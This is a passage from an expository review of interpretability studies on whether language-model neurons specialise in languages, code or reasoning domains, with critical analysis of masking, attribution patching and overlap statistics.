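Armstrong and colleagues did find specialists for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Neurons with a share above 60% made up 1.14% of the neurons in Qwen2.5, 0.65% in Llama 3.2 and 0.84% in Mistral, or about 8,200 in all.

Damage is the increase in the model's prediction loss after masking, measured in nats. An increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of 2.7. Masking the top 2% of neurons for a domain raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, beyond the effect of the random mask. On the other domains, the average change was between −0.060 and 0.006 nats. The largest effect was in Mistral, where masking the top Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, making the correct token about 5,300 times less likely, and raised the loss on English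 by 0.013 nats.

Most of the masked neurons are not specialists by the 60% rule. Mistral's four masks together contain about 36,700 neurons, but only about 3,850 neurons in the whole model exceed 60%. Masking a smaller set of 2,293 neurons still raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats, so the neurons with the strongest preference do matter. But Armstrong and colleagues did not mask the neurons above 60% separately, so the results do not show how much of the damage comes from masking specialists.

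The four masks hardly overlap, but this adds little evidence of selectivity. The subject masks also hardly overlap, with a Jaccard value below 0.002 for every pair except biomedicine and elementary science, yet applying them did much less selective damage.

The Spanish and Chinese neurons cluster in the final layers, where the model finalizes its next-word prediction. Masking the Chinese neurons may therefore impair the model's ability to produce Chinese words more than its ability to understand Chinese. A test of next-token prediction cannot distinguish between these effects.

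### Training text as an explanation

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast between languages and subjects to how much their tokens overlap. Each batch of training text adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. They argue that Chinese text mostly adjusts the neurons that process Chinese tokens and leaves those for English nearly unchanged. Over billions of tokens, this produces separate groups of neurons for the two languages, whereas biology and physics texts adjust largely the same neurons.

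This is plausible, but they inferred it from three finished models, without training a model to test it or measuring how far the domains overlapped in the training text. Their subject comparison also used short exam questions, while their language comparison used 512-token passages from sources as different as Wikipedia and programming exercises. Some of the specialisation may reflect the style of the texts.

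In all three models, damage rose steeply with the size of the mask for both Spanish and Chinese. If differences in tokens were the whole explanation, Spanish should have a less distinct set of neurons, because it shares an alphabet and many word fragments with English, while Chinese shares very little. Either a modest difference in tokens is enough to produce separate neurons, or something else contributes, such as grammar or the need to choose an output language.

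A direct test would be to train two small models on the same texts, but in one model replace every token in the biology texts with a duplicate, so that biology and physics share no tokens. If neurons that specialize in biology appeared only in that model, the result would support the explanation.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* examined six cultures and found culture-specific neurons mostly in the upper layers of four models. Because it always selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, its results cannot show whether cultures have more or fewer specialized neurons than languages do.

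### Code neurons and school mathematics

A neuron selective for one domain can still serve another that the researchers did not include. Armstrong and colleagues tested their language and code masks on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
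| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The code mask lowered accuracy by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points compared with the random mask. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, no other mask lowered it by more than 4 points.

The random masks changed the scores by +5.3, −8.0 and −6.7 points. Losing 2% of its neurons is unlikely to have made Qwen2.5 better at mathematics, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute that rise to sampling variation. With 150 problems, a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. The researchers also drew only one random mask per model, so they could not tell how much the result would change with another. The code mask's effect is probably too large to be due to chance, and it remains when the masked models are compared with the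 unmasked ones, with losses of 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points.

In Llama 3.2, however, the English mask lowered the mathematics score by 13.3 points and the Chinese mask lowered it by 10.0, so mathematics in that model does not depend on the code neurons alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the effect of the Chinese mask varies with the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training text, but they only presume those amounts. Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was probably trained on more Chinese mathematics than Llama 3.2, yet its Chinese mask lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

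The result is less surprising once mathematics counts as a domain. A neuron with an average activation of 1.8 on code and 0.4 on each of the three languages would have a code share of 0.60, which is the threshold for a specialist. If it also averaged 1.8 on mathematics, adding that domain would reduce its code share to 0.375. The neuron might respond to digits, symbols or a step-by-step layout. Han and colleagues place arithmetic and Python in the same domain.

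The code neurons are therefore more likely to be generalists than their label suggests. But a neuron that processes digits in both programs and word problems has the same function in both, and GSM8K does not test whether it combines information from the two.

### The same content in different languages

Researchers can ask the same question in different languages but not in different academic subjects, since a question about enzymes has no equivalent in contract law. A neuron that responds to a question and all its translations may be responding to the meaning, or to something else the versions share, such as the format or the expected type of answer.

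Wang and colleagues used this approach in 2024, mainly with the model BLOOMZ-7B and ten languages. Their tasks included factual questions about capital cities, a question-answering task, and XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Neuron sharing did not follow language families. In the upper layers, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French. BLOOMZ had more neurons that were active in every language than BLOOM, the same model before training on instructions.

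On XNLI, the neurons active in every language made up 9.85% of the total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 53.8% to 16.7% in English and from 41.8% to 3.5% in German. Removing the 3.12% that were active in only one language changed these scores by 0.1 points. Removing a random 15% of neurons cut accuracy by 0.7 points in English and did not reduce it in German.

These figures exaggerate the contrast between shared and specific neurons. Shared neurons are active in all ten languages, but each specific neuron is active in only one, so setting it to zero changes little in the other nine. If the specific neurons were evenly spread over the ten languages, only about 0.3% of the model's neurons would be both specific and active in any one language's test, compared with 9.85% for the shared neurons. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of 3.5% suggests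 that the model had stopped producing valid answers, which is a more general failure than losing the meaning of the sentences.

The question-answering task comes closer to testing integration across languages. The model received a new fact in English and then a question about it in another language, so it had to use information from both. Removing the neurons active in every language cut accuracy from 55.1% to 4.9% when the question was in German, but also from 96.2% to 11.0% when both the fact and the question were in English. The neurons were therefore necessary for the task in general, and the experiment did not isolate a role in connecting the languages.

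The random control was also much less stable on this task. Removing a random 5% of neurons reduced the Russian score from 30.6% to 0.8% and the Chinese score from 33.4% to 10.1%, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect of random removal as minimal.

### Shared neurons in later models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. They count a neuron as activated if removing it changes the model's output by more than a set amount, and as related to a language if this holds for every sentence in a sample. A shared neuron is related to all six languages tested: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. An exclusive neuron is related to a particular language but not to all six, so a neuron related to five of the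 languages counts as exclusive to each of them.

In 20 models, shared neurons and the exclusive neurons for each language each made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of a model to the next, along with performance in several languages. Within groups of similar models, the correlation between this ratio and performance averaged 0.92. A group can contain as few as three models, and three unrelated points would reach a correlation of 0.92 about 13% of the time. A high average over several groups is less likely to arise by chance.

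Removing either set did serious damage, while removing the same number of random neurons did almost none. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues calculated

importance = (rise in perplexity per shared neuron) / (rise in perplexity per exclusive neuron)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. In early models, such as the first LLaMA, removing shared neurons affected perplexity about as much as removing unshared ones. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons now support abstract thought that does not depend on any language.

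The size of this difference depends partly on the unit. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error in nats, so it magnifies large errors. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and removing the exclusive neurons adds 2 nats of error while removing the same number of shared neurons adds 6. Perplexity rises by 64 when the exclusive neurons are removed and by 4,024 when the shared neurons are removed. The shared neurons then appear 63 times as important, although removing them adds only three times as many nats.

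A rise in perplexity also does not show what the neurons do. Shared neurons are defined as those the model needs in all six languages, so they include any it needs for all text, such as neurons that keep activations in a usable range. The experiment supports the claim that newer models rely heavily on a small set of common components, but it does not show that those components reason or combine information.

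*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found a similar division among parameters. It compared zeroing the top 1% of parameters in a core shared by English, Chinese and French with doing the same in regions specific to each language. Zeroing the language-specific parameters did more selective damage.

### How sharing develops during training

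Riemenschneider and Frank, in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tested their hypothesis that separate representations of "house", "casa" and "Haus" merge as a model learns. They examined BLOOM models, mainly the one with 560 million parameters, at different stages of training. For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences with and without the concept and machine-translated them. They then scored every MLP neuron by how well its activation separated the two groups in each language.

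Languages came to share more of their top neurons for a concept during training. By the end, two languages shared on average about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a concept (a Jaccard overlap of 0.09). This is far more than the two or three that two random sets of 500 would share in a model of this size, but most of the top neurons still differed between languages.

The sharing occurred mostly in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 24. Early layers also had many neurons that could identify a concept, but these overlapped less across languages, probably because they responded to particular word fragments. A probe for the language of the text showed a complementary change, working well at every layer after 1,000 training steps. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer and lower in the middle layers than in the final layers.

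Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether the neurons influenced what the model wrote. They took the top 500 neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish text, fixed them at their typical activations for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. With neurons selected from Swahili text, the model never wrote in Swahili.

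This is good evidence that the neurons carry a meaning that is not tied to Spanish. The experiment added a signal rather than removing one, so it does not show that the model depends on these neurons. English may appear simply because BLOOM tends to produce it when nothing in the prompt indicates a language. The result also concerns 500 neurons acting together, so any one of them could still be polysemantic.

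If the middle layers use shared representations, some neurons have to convert between these and language-specific ones. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that language-specific neurons do the converting. Some would move a representation from a language's own region into a common space of meaning, and others would move it out again to produce text. This would fit the clusters of Spanish and Chinese neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found in the final layers.

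A neuron that responds to both "terremoto" and "earthquake" responds to redundant information, the same meaning in two languages, as the neuron for "dwelling" does. These experiments did not test for neurons that need different information from each language.

### Neurons that a language needs

A neuron may activate more strongly for one language than for others without being necessary for it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared neurons selected by activation with neurons selected by their contribution to the output in LLaMA-2 7B. To measure contribution, they pass the model's output score back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. A neuron's relevance is the share it receives. For each language, they select neurons whose relevance is unusually concentrated in a few inputs, which may miss neurons that contribute steadily to every sentence.

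They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Their score combines two quantities:

precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in the target language / original accuracy in the target language

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. For Vietnamese, masking the neurons that CRANE selected reduced accuracy from 0.372 to 0.223, a drop of 0.149. The largest drop in another language was 0.106, in English. This gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a final score of 0.47.

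| Target language | Selected by activation entropy | Selected by CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |
| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

Neurons selected by LAPE, the entropy method of Tang and colleagues, scored below random neurons in all three languages, and masking them hardly affected the answers. At least for these tests, this is strong evidence against assuming that a model needs a neuron because it activates more for some inputs than others.

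The results for CRANE are less clear. Le and Li state that it beats random selection throughout, but for Chinese it scored about half as well as random neurons, and its Chinese mask did more damage to Vietnamese than to Chinese. The model was also weak before masking. It scored only 0.372 in Vietnamese, and guessing among the four possible answers would give 0.25. The mask eliminated all of the model's advantage over guessing, which makes it hard to distinguish a language-specific loss from a general one.

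In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked whether language-specific neurons could help a model apply what it had learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of a task and tested them in languages such as Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. During the test, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with their average, a high value, a low value or zero. None of these changes consistently improved the results.

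Their measurements also suggest why studies disagree about whether language-specific neurons matter. In Llama 3.1, setting the neurons selected by entropy to zero greatly increased perplexity but reduced accuracy on XNLI by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Neurons that prefer a language may therefore matter more for writing it than for classifying sentences in it. That would help explain why Armstrong and colleagues measured large losses in next-token prediction, while entropy-selected neurons had a tiny effect on multiple-choice questions. This explanation is only partial, because XQuAD scores in Llama 3.1 barely fell when Mondal and colleagues selected the neurons by another activation measure.

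Fine-tuning (further training) the language-specific neurons did not help either. On XNLI, accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.1% after fine-tuning the Vietnamese neurons and 80.5% without it, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. But the training examples were in English, and Vietnamese neurons seldom fire on English text, so they would have received little training signal. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers each time, which may have hidden any difference between the sets of neurons.

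Chen and colleagues improved performance in the target languages by training selected neurons on ordinary text in those languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the exclusive neurons raised scores on translated school mathematics problems by an average of 4.0 points, while training random neurons lowered them by 0.6. In Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons added 5.7 points and training the exclusive ones added 3.6. However, experiments by Mondal and colleagues show that adjusting such neurons is not enough to transfer a skill from English.

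## Whether different tasks depend on the same neurons

A neuron can be active on a task without affecting the model's answer, as Le and Li found for neurons selected by activation entropy in LLaMA-2 7B. Researchers could measure each neuron's effect by replacing its activation and checking how the answer changes, but Qwen2.5 32B has 1.77 million MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every question. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once.

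### Attribution patching

The method starts from a minimal pair: two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. Han and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". They run the model on both prompts and record the activation of every neuron. They also measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". They then calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which this preference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all neurons. The score of a neuron is

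attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

They add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and rank the neurons by the total. Four imaginary neurons illustrate what makes a neuron rank high.

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
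| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and influences the verb. Replacing its activation with the one from the other prompt should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. B's activation differs more between the prompts than A's, but B hardly affects the choice of verb. C has the steepest gradient but scores zero because its activation is the same on both prompts. D's activation on the original prompt lowers the preference for "are". Han and colleagues use only neurons with positive scores, so they would rank A first and B second.

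The score is an estimate because a gradient describes only small changes. If A's effect levelled off at activations above 1.5, its gradient and score at 2.0 would both be zero, even though lowering the activation to 0.5 would still change the preference. Han and colleagues therefore also replaced activations directly.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks, with 20 in formal reasoning, 8 in language, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. A physical task might ask whether a rubber duck floats, and a social one how Ali feels after winning a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama). For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly, and dropped any task where it did so for less than 60% of pairs. They scored neurons at the last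 token of the prompt, just before the answer, and selected the top 0.1% for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks' top neurons was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by overlap alone. The groups matched the four domains well, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

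The direct test was to replace the activations of one task's top neurons while the model worked on a second task. The replacement values came from the second task's alternative prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's own tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss caused by other domains' neurons |
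|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs of tasks. Many of those pairs contain closely related tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Weighting each domain equally would lower the average loss within a domain from 25.9 points to 19.1, which is still far more than the loss across domains.

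The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling the neurons for a social task lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.074). Disabling other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, and the evidence that this differs from 7.9 is even weaker (p = 0.146). The evidence that social tasks have their own neurons therefore comes mainly from neuron overlap, where the difference was significant (p = 0.017). The results may be weaker for this domain because it mixes several operations, with tasks ranging from guessing an emotion to deciding which of two people is the boss.

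The size of the losses depends on the replacement value. A value from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average or a zero mostly removes information. In Qwen2.5 32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with alternative values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points, respectively. The selected neurons can change the answer, but the model gets most answers right without them. The separation between domains appeared with all three methods. With averages, for example, replacing formal neurons lowered scores by 8.0 points on other formal tasks and 0.6 points on tasks in other domains.

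Han and colleagues also give an example of free writing. They asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but reached the right physical conclusions. When they did the same to the top 5% of physical neurons, it wrote grammatically but reached the wrong conclusions. This contrast comes from a single question.

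### Neurons shared across domains

The 3.0% overlap across domains is 60 times the 0.05% expected for two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons. In Qwen2.5 32B, where each set has about 1,770 neurons, two tasks from different domains share about 90 neurons, compared with about two for random sets. So a minority of neurons contribute to tasks in more than one domain.

The apparent size of this minority depends on the threshold. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5 32B, with each domain weighted equally.

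| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected for random sets | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.50% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At 5%, the overlap across domains is only about four times the chance level, and the overlap within domains is 1.4 times the overlap across them. Han and colleagues conclude that the neurons with the highest scores are the most specialised, and that a wider threshold adds weaker neurons that many tasks share. These weaker neurons matter as a group, because replacing the top 5% for a task lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. But the top 5% is about 88,000 neurons, and no control shows how much replacing a random set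 of the same size would lower performance.

The comparison with random sets also exaggerates the sharing somewhat, because most of the selected neurons lie in the middle and late layers, and two sets drawn from the same part of a model will overlap more than two sets drawn from all of it. If every selected neuron came from the same quarter of the network, random sets of the 0.1% size would overlap by about 0.2%, and the observed 3.0% would be 15 times chance instead of 60. Under the same assumption, random sets of the 5% size would overlap by 11.1%, more than the observed 10.2%. The overlap between the 0.1% sets is therefore much stronger evidence of sharing than the overlap between the 5% sets.

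Han and colleagues classify a neuron as shared if they attribute it to two or more domains. They plot where these neurons lie and report that the domains use largely separate neurons within the same layers. However, they don't report how many neurons are shared in total, and they did not ablate the shared neurons separately. The total can't be calculated from the average overlap between pairs of domains. If every pair shares about 90 neurons, they could be the same 90 each time, which would make them candidates for hubs, or a different 90 for each pair.

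Replacing the top neurons from other domains lowers accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is evidence against a common core essential to every domain, since replacing the top neurons for arithmetic or physics would then also damage grammar. Shared neurons may matter more in physical and social reasoning, where the losses are about 4 points each, but even there the effect seems modest. Two tasks in the same domain share about four times as many top neurons as two tasks in different domains, but replacing one task's top neurons damages the other ten times as much. Either the neurons shared across domains have less influence, or accuracy drops only once enough neurons push an answer the wrong way.

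### Vocabulary, format and position

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so they might share neurons that respond to vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this by measuring the similarity of the prompts in four ways and grouping the tasks by each measure. Neuron overlap recovered the four domains better than any of these measures, scoring 0.78, compared with 0.39 for sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence), 0.36 for averaged word vectors, 0.12 for counts of shared words, and 0.04 for Qwen2.5's own input vectors.

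They also tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but the coefficient was 0.14 with sentence embeddings and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the other three. Similarity of meaning may therefore account for much of the pattern, though not all of it.

The other control was GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77% of the time in language but at most 9% of the time in the other domains. Random choices would give 25%, and GPT-2 scored lower in those domains because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. If the domain structure came from the wording of the prompts, GPT-2 should show it too, even though it fails the tasks outside language.

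GPT-2 showed the same structure, but more weakly. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The gap was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in each large model. Han and colleagues call this an order of magnitude weaker, although 0.37 is more than half of 0.68. When they left out the language tasks, the gap fell to 0.17 and was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

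This fits their view that the structure depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. But it does not prove it, because attribution patching needs a model that responds differently to the two prompts. Where GPT-2 gives the same answer to both, the scores may be mostly noise, and noisy sets overlap little regardless of what happens in the large models.

The format of the prompts may also affect the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks also use a template with two examples. Some neurons might respond to the layout or to the kind of answer it requires. That could raise the overlap among physical tasks and help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains.

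Part of the difference between language and the other domains could also come from the position of the word that changes between prompts. Only language neurons appear in the early layers, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the model parses a sentence before it reasons about it. But in language tasks such as "The actresses ___", the word that changes comes right before the answer, so neurons at that position receive different inputs from the first layer onwards. In "86 + 15 =", the last token is the same in both prompts, so neurons there cannot respond differently until attention heads have moved information about the numbers to that position.

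### Neurons that matter equally for both answers

Neuron C in the first table shows a limit of any method based on minimal pairs. A neuron that signals "this is a sum" has the same activation on both prompts in an arithmetic pair, so it scores zero, as does a neuron that keeps later activations in a usable range on every text. The model may need both neurons to produce any answer at all. Direct replacement with values from the alternative prompt has the same limit, since the two values are identical. Han and colleagues' results therefore concern neurons that help distinguish one answer from another, and they may leave out the most general neurons in the model.

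*RACE* provides evidence that different tasks depend on some of the same neurons. It scores each neuron by how much it adds to the combined output of its block, and ranks highly those whose contributions stay positive and steady over many tokens. A neuron with constant activation can therefore score well. The researchers selected the top five MLP neurons per layer for Python programming in Qwen3 4B, 180 in all, or about 0.05% of the total. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 264% on programming problems, 170% on mathematics and 741% on Wikipedia text. These correspond to loss increases of about 1.3, 1.0 and 2.1 nats, so removing the neurons ranked highest for code harmed predictions on Wikipedia text more than on code.

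The researchers then excluded neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text and selected the top 1% of each layer from the rest. Setting these to zero raised perplexity by 77% on programming, 24% on mathematics and 3% on Wikipedia. So a ranking for one domain can contain both a small group of neurons that all text relies on and a larger group whose effect is more selective. The neurons in the small group are generalists in the sense that removing them damages performance on all three kinds of text, but this does not show that they combine information from code and prose.

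*RACE* also measured the overlap among its sets for mathematics, code and general text at thresholds wider than 1%. The figures below are Jaccard overlaps of all three sets, averaged over layers.

| Units selected per layer | Attention units | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 |

Attention units are more widely shared at every threshold. The researchers suggest that many of them are reusable routing or integration neurons. Routing is plausible for attention units, but the overlap is not evidence of integration. Part of the overlap may come from fixed weights, because the score multiplies a unit's activation by its output weights. A unit with unusually large weights therefore tends to score higher in every domain.

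### Neurons inside experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* also uses a score that does not depend on minimal pairs. For each token, the researchers multiply a neuron's activation by the weight that the router gives to its expert. They square these products, add them up over a domain's text, take the square root, and multiply by the length of the neuron's output vector:

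importance = √(Σ (routing weight × activation)²) × length of output vector

This measures the overall size of what a neuron adds to the residual stream. The researchers applied it to six models and to text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They split each domain's documents in half and selected the top neurons in each layer for each half.

When 1% of neurons were selected, the two halves of a domain shared between 51% and 68% of their neurons, depending on the model, and different domains shared between 8.47% and 12.64%. Random sets would share 1%. Han and colleagues' Jaccard overlap of 4.7% across domains at the same threshold means that two sets shared about 9% of their neurons, which is within the range for the mixture-of-experts models. The close match may be a coincidence, given how different the domains and scores are, but the results do show that low overlap across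 domains is not limited to minimal pairs.

Even two halves of the same material share only half to two-thirds of their top neurons, so an overlap far below 100% does not by itself show that two tasks use different mechanisms.

The router could produce some of the separation even if neurons were not specialised, because sending code and medical text to different experts would make their top neurons differ. To check this, the researchers calculated how much the two halves of a domain would overlap if the same number of neurons were picked at random from each expert. At 6.25% selection, the real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher. They also divided each neuron's score by how often the router used its expert, and the overlap within domains still exceeded the overlap between them. Tokens that occur in every domain explain part of the sharing across domains, but the gap between within-domain and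 cross-domain overlap largely remained when the researchers used only those tokens.

A group of text can share few top neurons with any one other group but many with the other groups combined. The researchers compared nine groups, because they divided every domain except code into two formats. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group, 60% to 72% of a group's top neurons also appeared in the set of at least one other group. With nine independent random sets, the figure would be about 40%. Some of this sharing is between two formats of the same subject, so it does not all cross domains.

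Within a domain, two samples of multiple-choice questions shared 67% of their top neurons on average, two samples of free-form text shared 61%, and samples in different formats shared 35%. A set of "medicine neurons" identified from exam questions would therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when the model writes about medicine. This effect of format makes the shared templates in Han and colleagues' physical tasks a more serious concern.

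Some evidence also suggests that different tasks need different neurons. The researchers removed half of the neurons in Qwen3's experts, keeping those with the highest total importance over eleven domains. The reduced model solved 4.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of Python exercises. When they instead kept the neurons with the highest total over five domains of free-form text, it solved 66.8%. Both versions had the same number of neurons, so a high total over many domains was a poor guide to which neurons programming needs. However, the importance score covers only experts that the router chooses between. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token and are a plausible place for general neurons.

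### Units selected by contrast

Evidence from other units is less consistent. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that brain researchers use to locate language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activation differed most between the two. A unit is one of the numbers in the vector that leaves a transformer block, so a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.

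Ablating the top 1% of language units severely damaged performance on language tests in all ten models tested, while ablating random units had little effect. Ablating just 0.125% still reduced performance notably. The language units also responded less to arithmetic and C++ code than to sentences. But when the researchers used similar contrasts for the other domains, they found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in only four.

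Han and colleagues found separate neurons for formal reasoning in all six of their models. Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by activation alone, so some of the units may have responded to reasoning problems without affecting the answers. Their models were also smaller, with at most 13 billion parameters. Finally, every MLP neuron in a layer can add to every number in the residual stream, so each number mixes the contributions of many neurons and could hide their specialisation.

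Ablating language units may also impair more than language. When the researchers asked an intact Mistral 7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it completed the familiar sentence. Without its language units, it repeated the word "fool". A model in that state would probably fail at any task that requires it to write.

### Why activation and attribution seem to disagree

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons that specialise in an academic subject, whereas Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in at least five ways.

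| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Academic subjects | Language and three kinds of reasoning |
| Measure | Average activation | Attribution |
| Tokens | Every token of the question | The last token before the answer |
| Models | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Threshold | 60% of activation in one domain | Top 0.1% of neurons for each task |

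The same neuron can count as general when measured by activation and specialized when measured by attribution. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1.0 in each of four domains. On arithmetic, its activation is 1.5 for one answer and 0.5 for the other, but in the other three domains it is 1.0 for every answer. Arithmetic accounts for 25% of the neuron's total average activation, the same share as each other domain, so the neuron is general by activation. By attribution, it can score high on arithmetic but must score zero in the other domains.

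Token position could have a similar effect, because an average over a whole question dilutes a response that occurs only just before the answer. *RACE* selected code neurons from Qwen3 4B using either every token the model generated or only the first one. Setting the neurons selected from every token to zero reduced the score on Python problems from 82.3% to 3.2%, while doing the same to those selected from the first token reduced it to 70.4%. Position may not be the only cause of this difference, because using one token per problem also leaves much less data. The experiment also measured the loss in score, not the overlap between tasks.

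The threshold explains less, since Armstrong and colleagues' top 2% of neurons for different subjects hardly overlapped either. But masking one subject's neurons in their study harmed that subject at most 2.4 times as much as the others, while Han and colleagues' average ratio was about 10. Han and colleagues' ratios varied widely across domains, with 44 for language neurons but only about 4 for physical and social neurons. The physical and social domains are the closest to academic subjects, since both consist of everyday questions in English prose, and for them the gap between the studies is fairly small.

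The six large models show no clear trend with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in both the 24-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models, and 4.3 in the largest. GPT-2 showed weaker structure than the large models, which could be an effect of its size, but it also failed most of the tasks.

The choice of domains is the most likely explanation. Armstrong and colleagues used the same measure, threshold and models but switched from subjects to languages and code, and they found thousands of specialist neurons, although the style of the texts also changed. Answering questions about biomedicine and the humanities may also require much the same operation, recalling a fact and matching it to an answer. If neurons specialise in operations more than in subject matter, different subjects would share neurons while arithmetic and grammar would not, and both studies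 would be right.

No study appears to have varied these differences one at a time. The simplest test would be to calculate activation shares for Han and colleagues' 46 tasks in one of their own models, at the last token of each prompt. If the tasks still separated by domain, the use of attribution would not be needed to explain the result. If they didn't, many of the neurons that look like specialists when measured by attribution would be generalists when measured by activation.

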